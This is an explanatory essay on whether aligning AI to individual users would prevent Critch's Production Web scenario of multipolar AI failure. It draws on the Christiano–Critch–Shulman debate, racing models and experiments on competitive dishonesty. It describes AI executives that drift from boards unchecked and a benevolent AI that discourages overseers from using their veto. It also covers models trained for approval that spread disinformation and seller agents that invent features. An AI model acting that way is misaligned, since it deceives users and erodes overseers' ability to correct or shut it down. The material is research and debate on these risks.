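Suppose engineers solved single-user alignment, so that every company, ministry and household had AI systems that reliably tried to do what it wanted. Could the Production Web still happen? AI risk researchers debated this in 2021 in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch thought something close to it could still happen. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman thought the scenario made sense only if the companies' AI systems were failing their own users. On their view, ordinary alignment research would remove most of the danger Critch attributes to competition.

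### Why do the shareholders end up with nothing?

Kosoy objected that the management assistants in Critch's Production Web story do not pursue the goals of the people who own and use them, so the disaster is ordinary misalignment happening in many companies at once. She granted that a world with many AI systems brings technical problems of its own. Systems that each serve their own user well might still deal with one another wastefully, like herders who overgraze a shared pasture. An aligned system might have to compete with unaligned ones already on the market, which would rule out safety measures that reduce capability. She suspected that aligned systems can't avoid such reductions entirely and will need a head start. A system with several users also has to balance their goals. But she found none of these problems in the story.

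Christiano pressed the same objection by asking where the profits go. A company that faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, so for years it might look just like one that didn't serve them. The two would differ in how they used their wealth, because competition forces companies to produce and invest a great deal but doesn't determine who finally gets the proceeds. In the story, the owners of the most productive companies in history run out of air, so at some point each company must have stopped delivering anything to them. Christiano asked Critch to explain why an aligned chief executive would let that happen.

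Two other parts of the story puzzled him. The board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or appeasing it, yet an aligned chief executive would presumably tell them and want their help avoiding a catastrophe. The factories also keep getting electricity and raw materials, so something is securing the inputs machines need. AI systems working for people would put the same effort into securing oxygen and farmland.

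Critch's wording gave the objection some support. He described the companies as steered by opaque parameters, which Christiano took to mean that they were misaligned. Critch replied that he would have said "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use "misaligned."

Another participant questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies try to raise their share price, and doing so can hurt the shareholders themselves. Someone may own stock in a company whose factory poisons her town, or in one that exploits her as a locked-in customer. If she also owns shares in a competitor, one company's gain can lower the value of her other shares. Software that pursued the share price perfectly would do all of this more effectively. We can still call the result misalignment, but it is between the company and its owners and existed before AI. Software that does exactly what the company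 asks will not fix it.

### The board that stops checking

Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the board, whose directors use these "alignment check-ins" to correct decisions that depart from what they want. But the meetings make the company slower than its competitors, so the directors tell the executive to act without check-ins more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway.

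Boards everywhere are doing the same, and each wishes the others would stop. They fail to agree to slow down, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle. The companies agree on simple things, such as raising production, but not on complicated ones, such as keeping people safe. Each board approves its own small losses of control, and the losses add up. The check-in resembles the approval step in the freight example. Critch attributes the failure mainly to the bargaining among boards.

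Christiano called this executive plainly misaligned because it keeps the directors content with each decision while moving further from what they really want. He said we would get the same behaviour by putting existing machine-learning systems in charge with no progress on alignment. He compared the executive to someone who takes your belongings and won't return them unless you check on him every day. If a system behaves well only when people can check, and understands that what it does unchecked will kill them, Christiano considers it a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. But he agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining with other companies.

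How much harm comes from dropping the check-ins depends largely on what they are for. The executive may need them for information, because it can't know whether the directors would rather build a new warehouse or keep the park beside the old one. Without check-ins it will sometimes guess wrong, and the company will gradually move away from what the directors want on matters of taste. But the executive doesn't need to ask whether the directors want to stay alive. If the check-ins instead restrain an executive that would otherwise disregard the board, dropping them could be fatal, but then the system was never aligned. Critch's example starts with an executive that needs information, but its outcome is easier to explain if the board had been restraining the executive.

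Another commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano were imagining check-ins that take different amounts of work. If a small team can complete a check-in within a couple of days, a system that needs one is only slightly misaligned, and the board drops the check-ins because of competition. If each check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system has a serious problem. If the commenter is right, Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as AI becomes more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

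### Alignment as a degree

Critch thought part of the disagreement came from treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He uses "alignment" for a quantity that research can increase, and he considers it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 would stay at 1. If a company's software kept 99.99 per cent of its remaining alignment at each of a million decisions, it would end up with almost none.

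This arithmetic holds only if the losses compound and nobody repairs them. Suppose each decision still removes 0.01 per cent of the remaining alignment, but corrections also recover 1 per cent of the total loss each time. Alignment then settles at about 99 per cent, however many decisions follow. This result depends on correction continuing, and the boards in Critch's example are giving it up.

Critch considered the possibility that an AI system close enough to perfect alignment would notice where it departs from its owner's wishes and correct itself. He doubted that the range of "close enough" is wide, or that anyone can define it for one owner without considering how other parties are bargaining. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought even a single scale was too simple. But he didn't consider an AI executive whose actions lead to its owners' deaths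 a borderline case.

The choice of definition matters mainly because it affects which research people fund. Better alignment techniques would help if executives drift from what directors want because they can't work it out without asking, since check-ins would become quicker or unnecessary. But if boards knowingly accept worse alignment because their competitors do, they need an agreement with those competitors. Critch admitted that companies would be less tempted to accept worse alignment if alignment were easier, cheaper and faster.

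### Deals between machines

Critch also suggested that the parts of each society that run production might cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do, and eventually overwhelm them. Christiano asked for a concrete example and offered a test case in which the United States and China each have a widget industry. If American firms shared their techniques freely with Chinese firms, the two countries might make more widgets. But those firms would lose out to others that charged for their techniques, which is also what American owners would want. He therefore saw no reason for firms devoted to production to join forces against their owners.

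Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. He worried that the parts of a company best at striking such deals would gradually take it over. Companies would select these parts for speed and simplicity, so the parts would be less aligned with human existence than the original company. Each deal would look good for the company when considered alone, so the parts would pass as aligned. In Critch's summary, the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, though each part is aligned well enough with the people around it that they let it continue.

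But a discount that benefits both companies should also benefit both sets of owners. The example shows automated firms cooperating, but not how their interests come to differ from their owners'. To explain that, Critch needs a further assumption, such as directors who can't see the combined effect of many good deals, or software that favours its own growth. Software that favours its own growth is misaligned in Christiano's sense. Directors who can't see the combined effect could still have software that would explain it honestly if they asked and it could forecast well enough.

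### The same events told as an alignment failure

Christiano had written a similar story a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what developers intend, and "inner" alignment concerns whether the trained system adopts that objective. In Christiano's story, inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem. The machines' intentions are natural extensions of their training objectives, but those objectives are not what people really wanted. He thought this case somewhat improbable. He also made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

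Critch said the future in Christiano's story was very much the kind that most worried him. He asked which machines were misaligned, and whether "misaligned" described each machine or the whole ecosystem. Christiano insisted that the story was not about machines that were each trying to help but whose interactions led to a bad outcome. One commenter thought the difference between this story and the Production Web was only semantic, because in both the systems fail to do what people want and at least partly deceive them.

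Even so, the two stories suggest different ways to prevent catastrophe. Critch's approach allows that monitoring, good institutions and weaker competition might keep imperfect systems in check indefinitely. In Christiano's story, as the same commenter described it, people try that kind of vigilance and it works for a while, then fails catastrophically. Someone who finds this account convincing will want to fix the systems themselves, because monitoring would only delay the failure.

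Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for an alignment research newsletter, thought each depended on failures of both alignment and coordination. If people fixed either failure, or made it much less severe, he no longer found the story very plausible. Critch agreed. That concedes a good deal to Christiano and Kosoy, because it means that sufficiently good alignment would make these stories implausible even if coordination stayed poor, though good coordination could also do so even if the systems were poorly aligned. The remaining disagreement is over whether alignment or coordination is easier to improve, and over disasters that don't need both failures.

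Both views are compatible with people not understanding AI systems' decisions. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano accepts that people may come to rely on decisions that only AI systems understand. He doesn't consider this inherently bad, since most people already don't understand most things. He cares whether the decisions serve goals those people like. By that standard, the Production Web's opacity would be tolerable if its software served its owners' goals, but the owners would need good evidence of this before they stopped checking.

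### Honest advisers to a few governments

Shulman argues that governments would have aligned AI too. If alignment worked well enough that a leader's own system would not blatantly lie about an approaching extermination, superintelligent advisers would tell the major powers what war or unregulated AI havens would likely lead to, including the leaders' own deaths. Companies locked in competition might be unable to stop by themselves, but governments with authority over them could force them to.

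Shulman thought there were few enough of these governments to make a bargain feasible. In 2021 he put the combined output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, and noted that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They could also give up a lot of speed, money or capability to make their AI safe (a large *alignment tax*) and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. Within each country, aligned advisers would help the government detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it.

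He concluded that reasonably effective alignment to individual users would eliminate most of the risk. He recognised that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the superpowers could prevent it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on what happens after engineers make AI obedient, raises a similar concern. It concludes that humanity could survive for a while with a few governments controlling a handful of superintelligent systems, but that surviving indefinitely would require some further condition.

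Critch doubted that the moment for action would be so easy to recognise. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to put efficient business ahead of those values, but the shift is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. The subculture comes to dominate A's public discussion and makes A more productive through fully automated companies. A then threatens B, but by now A's leaders have little power over the subculture. B responds by letting a similar subculture grow. No single change is large enough to prompt an intervention.

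This describes well how human officials might miss the danger. It is less convincing when every official has an adviser that can forecast extinction, since adding up many small changes is part of forecasting. But the leaders would have to ask their advisers about the long run before the subculture had taken their power.

People would also have to act on what their AI systems told them. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a comment in the debate over *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares honest AI warnings to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Those reports already warn of dire consequences with broad scientific agreement, yet governments have done too little. Short-term interests can capture a political system, and AI could make this worse by giving them better tools for shaping public opinion.

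Shulman addressed the comparison with climate change in 2021. He expected leaders facing imminent death to act more as they have over nuclear war, where each side has a selfish reason for restraint. That seems right for a danger that is near, certain and shared. A slow loss of ordinary people's influence is more like climate change, because it brings benefits along the way and leaders suffer last. Some leaders might even gain from it. Honest advisers therefore offer much better protection against extinction than against disempowerment.

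### The flash-war counterexample

Another commenter offered Shulman a version of Critch's military story in which nobody lies and no leader knowingly takes an enormous risk. The leaders of hostile states delegate most military decisions to AI systems, which they believe are extremely competent at making them. The systems are mostly aligned but less competent than the leaders believe. They recommend hair-trigger commitments, such as "if you attack, we will certainly retaliate", and tell their leaders exactly what these involve. They also persuade the leaders, in good faith, that the commitments won't lead to an existential catastrophe.

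Something then triggers the commitments. The leaders don't intervene, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they think the systems are still their best chance. Neither side knows how far the other will go, the systems bargain badly, and the war continues until civilisation collapses beyond recovery or everyone is dead. At every step, the people and the systems believe they are doing what is best for their own side.

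Aligning every AI system to its user does not rule out catastrophe. A system can reliably try to do what its user wants and still be bad at it, just as a devoted lawyer can lose a case.

Shulman answered that leaders would be unlikely to hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that incompetent. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should also be reasonably good at forecasting the consequences. Bargaining could still end in mutual destruction, but that shouldn't surprise the leaders much, because their AI would have told them how likely it was.

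The commenter was less confident in the leaders. They might see a system outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it does so in this one. Competitive pressure could make them deploy it before anyone had investigated properly. Governments have delegated to overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control, they might not do so during a fast war, for fear of giving the enemy a decisive advantage. If leaders did judge their systems' competence correctly, that might be because researchers had already built realistic simulations and tools for examining how AI systems handle conflict with one another.

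Shulman's answer is persuasive if AI gets better at forecasting conflict as it gains the other abilities that make leaders trust it. The counterexample depends on forecasting lagging behind those abilities. Even a brief lag could matter, because states may delegate as soon as a system seems better than their officers. Testing an AI military adviser for loyalty would not reveal the lag, so evaluators would have to test the adviser's judgment about war separately, including against other AI systems.

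### Owners who do not mind

Aligned software can protect its owners from an outcome they don't want, but not from one they want or don't care about. Critch said this about the members of his subculture, who put power and efficiency ahead of preserving humanity and whose technology is aligned with them.

Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, described a more ordinary person with this attitude. Bob's AI systems plan business strategy and eventually put all the resources in the universe into thriving twenty-first-century businesses. Suppose Bob knew this would happen and preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which his own business did less well. His choice looks like misuse of AI, but the outcome may also have been an accident on the part of the legislators and technology makers who left such a decision to him.

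Most owners would not go nearly as far as Bob. A company may just want to replace its employees, and a government may want police who never refuse an order. Neither has to dislike people or wish them dead. Obedient AI makes both goals easier to achieve, so gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system obeys its user. The displaced workers might have loyal AI systems too, but good advice doesn't give them jobs or incomes, or make the government need their votes.

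In comments on his earlier essay about which areas of AI research matter for human survival, Critch argued that giving everyone more individual power through user-aligned systems won't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. Competition and quarrels over what each system is doing could intensify. He wanted AI systems that fit safely into society, which for him includes being transparent and visibly fair. He was answering a commenter who had suggested that AI could help people understand and influence the structure of society, and that getting it to do so is itself a single-user alignment problem. Aligned AI could help people resist being replaced, but it would be just as available to those replacing them, who may have more money to spend on it.

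### A benevolent AI with no competitors

People may lose control to a well-meaning system even without competition. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a single AI system whose settled goal is human welfare. People hold a veto, the power to change the system's goal or switch it off. If they used it, the system would achieve less of that goal. Any chance of an override therefore reduces how much the system can expect to achieve, whatever its other goals. For example, a 2 per cent chance of an override that would halve what the system could achieve lowers its expected achievement by 1 per cent.

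A system whose goal is human flourishing can't solve this problem by killing people. It can still make those who hold the veto less likely to use it, for instance by influencing them or becoming indispensable. They would keep their formal authority but never exercise it. Clark points out that fiction and earlier work on AI risk describe this condition, usually as the result of drift, human delegation or an instruction taken too literally. He claims that it can also follow from a correctly specified benevolent goal.

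The mathematics concerns how much such a system would be deterred by the harm to its overseers. Clark assumes that the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, that capturing the overseers harms only them, and that the system sees no value in being corrected. He also sets the most the goal could achieve equal to the population's total welfare, which he calls a stipulation without evidence behind it. The harm then deters the system only if

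share of the population holding the veto ≥ share of the goal that capture would recover

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,000 officials, one millionth of the population, hold the veto on behalf of 8 billion people. Even if capture destroyed all of the officials' welfare, the 1 per cent gain in the example above would be 10,000 times as large as their loss. Other drawbacks of capturing them might still deter the system. If everyone held an effective share of the veto, the left-hand side would be 1 and the condition would always hold. Under these assumptions, concentrating oversight in a small expert body is risky, although practical decisions often require one.

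Clark limits the argument to systems that treat their objective and competence as settled. Whether real systems do this is contested, and nobody has tested the part about competence. A system has a reason to keep the veto if it expects correction to improve its work or, under certain conditions, if it is uncertain about its goal. Clark acknowledges that he has shown only the direction of an incentive, not its size, so he can't predict what a given system would do.

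Clark's imagined system isn't necessarily aligned with its user in Christiano and Shulman's sense. If users want to keep a working off switch, a system that reliably tries to do what they want will leave it working. The paper gives a reason to prefer this kind of obedience to a fixed goal of maximising welfare. If one of Critch's boards repeatedly orders its executive to stop asking, it may end up choosing systems that treat their instructions as settled. Competition would then favour the kind of system Clark worries about.

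### The Production Web with obedient software

In version 1c of the Production Web, banks automate and countries loosen their rules. If every company in that scenario had software that reliably tried to do what its board wanted, the early years would hardly change, because companies would still automate to keep up with their competitors.

The middle of the story changes more. Board members who wonder whether their company is serving humanity can ask and get an honest answer. If they want a factory closed, the company closes it. Profits reach the people the board wants to pay, so the owners don't become poor while their companies grow rich. Directors don't find out too late that their own facilities are defended against them.

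Running out of oxygen is now much harder to explain, because the directors need it too. All the boards and their governments would hear the same warning, so they could agree to stop together, even though each board might reason that its own factories use only a little of the air and that stopping alone would achieve nothing. With AI advice this good, extinction would require that leaders fail to agree despite facing their own deaths, that the AI advisers make a serious error, or that the owners accept the result.

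Aligning every AI system to its user would prevent the systems from betraying their owners and remove much of the risk of extinction, but most of gradual disempowerment would remain. Countries that loosen their rules would still attract companies, because the companies' AI systems would obey boards that decided to move. Citizens who asked their government for a shutdown would still face opposition from the companies and everyone who depends on them. The companies might even be harder to oppose, because their AI systems would defend the owners' interests loyally and well. People without shares would have no claim on what those systems produced. If the state automated its police, it would no longer need officers who could refuse an unjust order.

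The revised story also assumes that the boards buy obedient software. If that software is slower or more expensive than the alternative, a company that insists on it faces a disadvantage called an alignment tax. Its board may then give up some alignment for the same reason that Critch's board gave up its check-ins. How often that happens depends on the size of the tax and the pressure from competitors.

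## How strong is competitive pressure, and does safety research relieve it?

A company that buys obedient software, or pays people to check what its software does, gives up some speed or money. If the loss is small, careless rivals will take a very long time to overtake it, but a large loss could make careful companies disappear within a few years. In the 2021 debate over the Production Web, Paul Christiano expected the loss to be tiny unless aligning AI with its user proves hard, while Andrew Critch expected it to be large enough to determine which companies win.

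### How fast do careful owners fall behind?

Suppose owners in a highly automated economy reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, and one owner reinvests only 95 per cent because she spends more on human life. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, her share of the world would have fallen by about half.

A short formula checks this. If your rivals' wealth grows by a factor G and yours grows at a fraction r of their rate, your wealth grows by a factor of G^r. Your holdings relative to theirs therefore change by the factor

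G^r ÷ G = G^(r − 1)

If everyone earns the same return on what they reinvest, growth is proportional to saving, and r is 95/99, or about 0.96. With G = 10,000, the factor is 0.69, so the careful owner loses about 31 per cent of her relative position. This is a smaller loss than Christiano's "about half", which strengthens his argument.

The result changes a great deal when r does:

| Your growth rate as a fraction of your rivals' | Rivals grow 100-fold | Rivals grow 10,000-fold | Rivals grow 100-million-fold |
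|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

These are relative losses. An owner whose wealth grows at half her rivals' rate still becomes 100 times richer in the time they become 10,000 times richer. She is in danger only if her much richer neighbours can outbid her for land and water, or take her property by force. Christiano therefore thought competition would do its most obvious harm through insecure property rights, a race for resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates.

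He also pointed out that taxes usually transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save less. If the 10,000-fold growth takes fifty years, the gap between the 95 per cent saver and the 99 per cent saver is about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, and an annual wealth tax of that size on the 99 per cent saver would close it. At r = 0.5 the gap is about 9 points a year, and closing it would require an extraordinarily high tax.

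Low-tax countries could attract the fast savers, as countries with loose rules do in version 1c of the Production Web. Christiano thought this would happen even more slowly, and that owners have typically lost much more property in war. If an owner had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, she would have only a 36 per cent chance of still owning anything after fifty years. A risk that large matters more to her than how much her rivals save. Competition may affect this risk, though, because a faster-growing bloc can also buy more weapons.

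### Saving or speed

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when people who care only about power might quickly outcompete everyone else. That would require r to be well below 1, but ordinary human spending won't lower it much in an economy this productive.

Human oversight could leave an owner far behind her competitors, because the fraction r depends on what she earns as well as on how much she reinvests. If waiting for human approval reduces the 95 per cent saver's returns by a tenth, r falls to about 0.86, and her relative holdings after 10,000-fold growth fall to 0.28. If waiting halves her returns, r falls below 0.5 and her relative holdings fall below 0.01. A short delay can greatly reduce returns, because the second-fastest firm earns nothing from a customer who always accepts the fastest quote.

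On Christiano's view, people don't have to supervise the work that software does at high speed. An owner can let her software trade at full speed and decide only what to do with the profits, and she can take a week to decide without delaying any trades. This works if she can trust the software unsupervised. Otherwise she has to check its work, which slows it down. Critch thought that even with good software, preserving human values would by default require further sacrifices, because coordinating with others is difficult.

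Andrew Critch's story of cultures A and B was meant to show how small advantages add up. Christiano asked why A′, the business-minded subculture within A, would win in the first place, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to gain influence later.

Critch answered that when people in B try to gain influence, the easiest way is often to invest in A′'s companies or copy them, which makes organisations like A′ more common. These organisations can cooperate easily because they all want power, and they have a reason to convince B that they are harmless. Critch connected this with a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate better, and that AI may increase this advantage.

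Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but still wanted to know how it got ahead. He also thought Dai's suggestion was a different claim from Critch's. His objection seems right as far as it goes. A pension fund that buys shares in a ruthless company still receives dividends and can spend them on pensions. It loses control only if the company stops paying dividends, the fund's managers come to share the company's priorities, or the company gains enough political power to change the rules. Critch's story could include any of these, but small differences in growth don't automatically produce them.

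### Companies that can afford to be slow

Another objection is that real markets are less efficient than the Production Web requires. One commenter, who admired Critch's post, noticed that almost all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. But big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much. He expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors.

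A second commenter thought the slow scenarios require people to keep failing to coordinate and shut the systems down, even when they have opportunities and good reasons to do so. He knew of no exact historical parallel, but thought the response to Covid and the lead-up to the Second World War came close.

Market inefficiency mostly delays the effects of competition. If long contracts and loyal customers cut the quarterly loss of business in the freight example from 3 per cent to 1, a firm that kept human approval would still have 82 per cent of its business after five years, instead of 54. After twenty years it would have 45 per cent. The delay could be long enough for a government to act, or for better software to make the approval step quicker. But a company that can ignore its competitors can often ignore its customers and workers too, so weak competition doesn't guarantee that people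 keep control.

### A race to build the first AI

If careful companies do fall behind, they have a reason to become less careful. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* cites AI companies "racing to the bottom" on safety as an example of a RAAP, because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. The relevant mathematical model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Carl Shulman later took Christiano's side in the debate with Critch.

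In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

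Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

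(s × e) / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety in winning the race, n is the number of teams, and e is how hostile they are to each other. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. If the two teams were half as hostile to each other, they would choose complete safety.

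Surprisingly, disaster is always least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety in that case. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks and can still win if its rival is weaker. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42 per cent, because the more capable team always wins but cuts its precautions if the other is close behind. Public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and capability matters little.

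In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case in their model where teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores, and independent websites rank their models. If the model is right, tests that reassure the public could also make the race more dangerous by showing a company how close its nearest rival is. The effect may be weaker in practice, because a ranking of finished products doesn't show how near anyone is to the next breakthrough.

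In the model, competition determines the level of safety, but the disaster comes from one winner's AI, so the model describes a takeover better than gradual disempowerment. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But an AI system that keeps making expensive mistakes may take longer to sell than a reliable one, which would give a company a commercial reason to make it safer.

### What teams do with safety research

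Armstrong and colleagues leave safety research out of their model, but adding it shows why researchers can reasonably disagree about whether it helps. An example is the five teams above, with μ = 1, e = 1 and an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

Suppose that, because of research, complete safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a full point. A team then gains only half as much by skipping precautions. The equilibrium level of safety doubles to 0.4, and the risk falls to 60 per cent.

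Now suppose that research makes the shortcuts less dangerous instead. Before the research, a team that took every shortcut gained one point of speed and made disaster certain. Afterwards, it gains the same point but causes disaster only half the time. If no other shortcuts exist, all five teams take every one, and the risk is 50 per cent. But if the teams can find further shortcuts, each as dangerous per point gained as the improved ones, they will take those too, because each point of speed is now less dangerous than before. The equilibrium level of safety then falls to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

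The increase to 90 per cent depends on a nearly unlimited supply of shortcuts and on everyone hating to lose, so it is not a forecast, but it does show that research can fail to reduce risk even when it works as intended. A tool that lets directors review a week of automated decisions in an hour makes a precaution easier to take. But a filter that blocks an AI system's worst errors might persuade a hospital to use the system a year earlier, with less supervision. The same piece of research could have both effects.

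### A threshold or a tax?

Critch's view of safety research is close to the case in which companies use it to deploy sooner. He thinks that when a company deploys a system depends mainly on when it becomes reliable enough, and that companies don't try to make it as reliable as possible. He expects "enough" to mean, by default, reliable enough to protect or increase the owner's competitive advantage. A system could meet that standard long before it was safe to release into a world full of competing systems.

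Suppose a company will deploy a system once it does what it should in 99 per cent of cases, and alignment research lets the company reach that threshold in 2030 instead of 2032. On Critch's view, the world gets equally unreliable systems two years earlier and has less time to prepare agreements and institutions.

Christiano found this hard to reconcile with the Production Web, where companies adopt less robustly aligned systems because those systems are more capable. Critch had earlier written that he could treat reliability as roughly the only factor in deployment decisions. In that case, the companies in his story would have waited for more robustly aligned systems. His threshold removes much of the inconsistency, since a company can require a minimum level of alignment and still give up alignment above that level for capability. But if alignment competes with speed above the minimum, research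 that reduces the speed or capability lost to alignment should affect the company's choice.

The alignment tax is the competitive disadvantage of using a better-aligned system, and safety research could reduce it. A company might have to choose between two systems, one of which follows its owner's wishes more faithfully but lowers the company's growth rate by 20 per cent. If it chose the faithful system, then by the time its rivals had grown 10,000-fold, its size relative to theirs would be only 16 per cent of what it was at the start. If research cut the handicap to 2 per cent, the figure would be 83 per cent, which many more boards would accept. Shulman considered competition the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, and a smaller tax would weaken that reason.

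A rule requiring all companies to use the more faithful system would also remove the handicap, like the approval rule in the freight example. Research would make such a rule easier to enforce, because a company would have less to gain by breaking it.

If Critch is right, companies will respond to easier alignment by releasing systems sooner, with about the same reliability, whereas if Christiano is right, they will release more reliable systems. The evidence is hard to interpret because each new system can also do more, and a system that is safe enough to draft letters may not be safe enough to run a company. Critch and Christiano left the question of timing open, partly because so much information about companies' plans is confidential.

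### Training language models to win

Researchers have directly tested the narrower question of whether competition makes language models less honest. In the best-known experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce messages like the ones the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. For each of the three tasks, they used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked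 the messages for problems such as false product claims and disinformation.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of contests against posts by the untrained model. The proportion containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In one example, a news article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. After the same kind of training, Llama won 55.9 per cent of its sales contests, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in total across the two models, and harm increased in nine of the ten cases even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

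The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures came from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent in relative terms, less than the variation between repeated checks. The election figures also combine results from different models.

Success and dishonesty didn't always increase together either. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent under one method, while its win rate hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular, while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent with text feedback.

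El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased, by averages of 19 and 18 per cent. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. They also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and the trained Llama model's version won 520 of 925 comparisons. The training therefore made the model more persuasive to people, but the test didn't measure whether they could spot false claims.

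El and Zou compared their trained model with an untrained one, but not with one trained on messages chosen at random, so they can't separate the effect of rewarding popularity from the effect of extra training. Their experiment shows what can happen when developers optimise a model for approval. Competition gives developers a reason to do so, but the experiment doesn't measure how strong that reason is, and a monopolist who wanted to sell more could train a model in the same way.

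### Sellers with the same instructions

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied competition without any extra training. They built two markets, one with ten real software tools for collecting data from Amazon and the other with ten for Instagram. They ran every tool in advance, so they knew which of 360 questions each could answer. In every round, AI agents acting for the sellers could rewrite the tools' descriptions, and their only instruction was to get selected more often. AI agents acting for the buyers then chose a tool from the descriptions.

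With all five models, sellers claimed more and more features. The researchers counted a claim as unsupported if the feature was missing from the sample of the tool's output they showed the seller. By the end, Amazon sellers running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 unsupported claims per description, while those running on the other four models averaged at most 0.8. With the Gemini sellers, buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random. With the other four models, buyers did about as well as before, although the best tool often lost customers to other capable ones.

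All the sellers had the same instruction and incentive, so the tenfold difference comes from the models. This is good news for alignment research because it suggests that a developer can build a model that stays fairly honest under competition. But vendors choose which model to use, and a vendor with a bad tool would have a good reason to prefer the less honest model. In the Gemini markets, between a quarter and two fifths of buyers' choices went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

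Telling AI agents to be honest may not be enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told AI merchants in a simulated market to be honest, but under competitive pressure the merchants still invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, depending on the model (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*).

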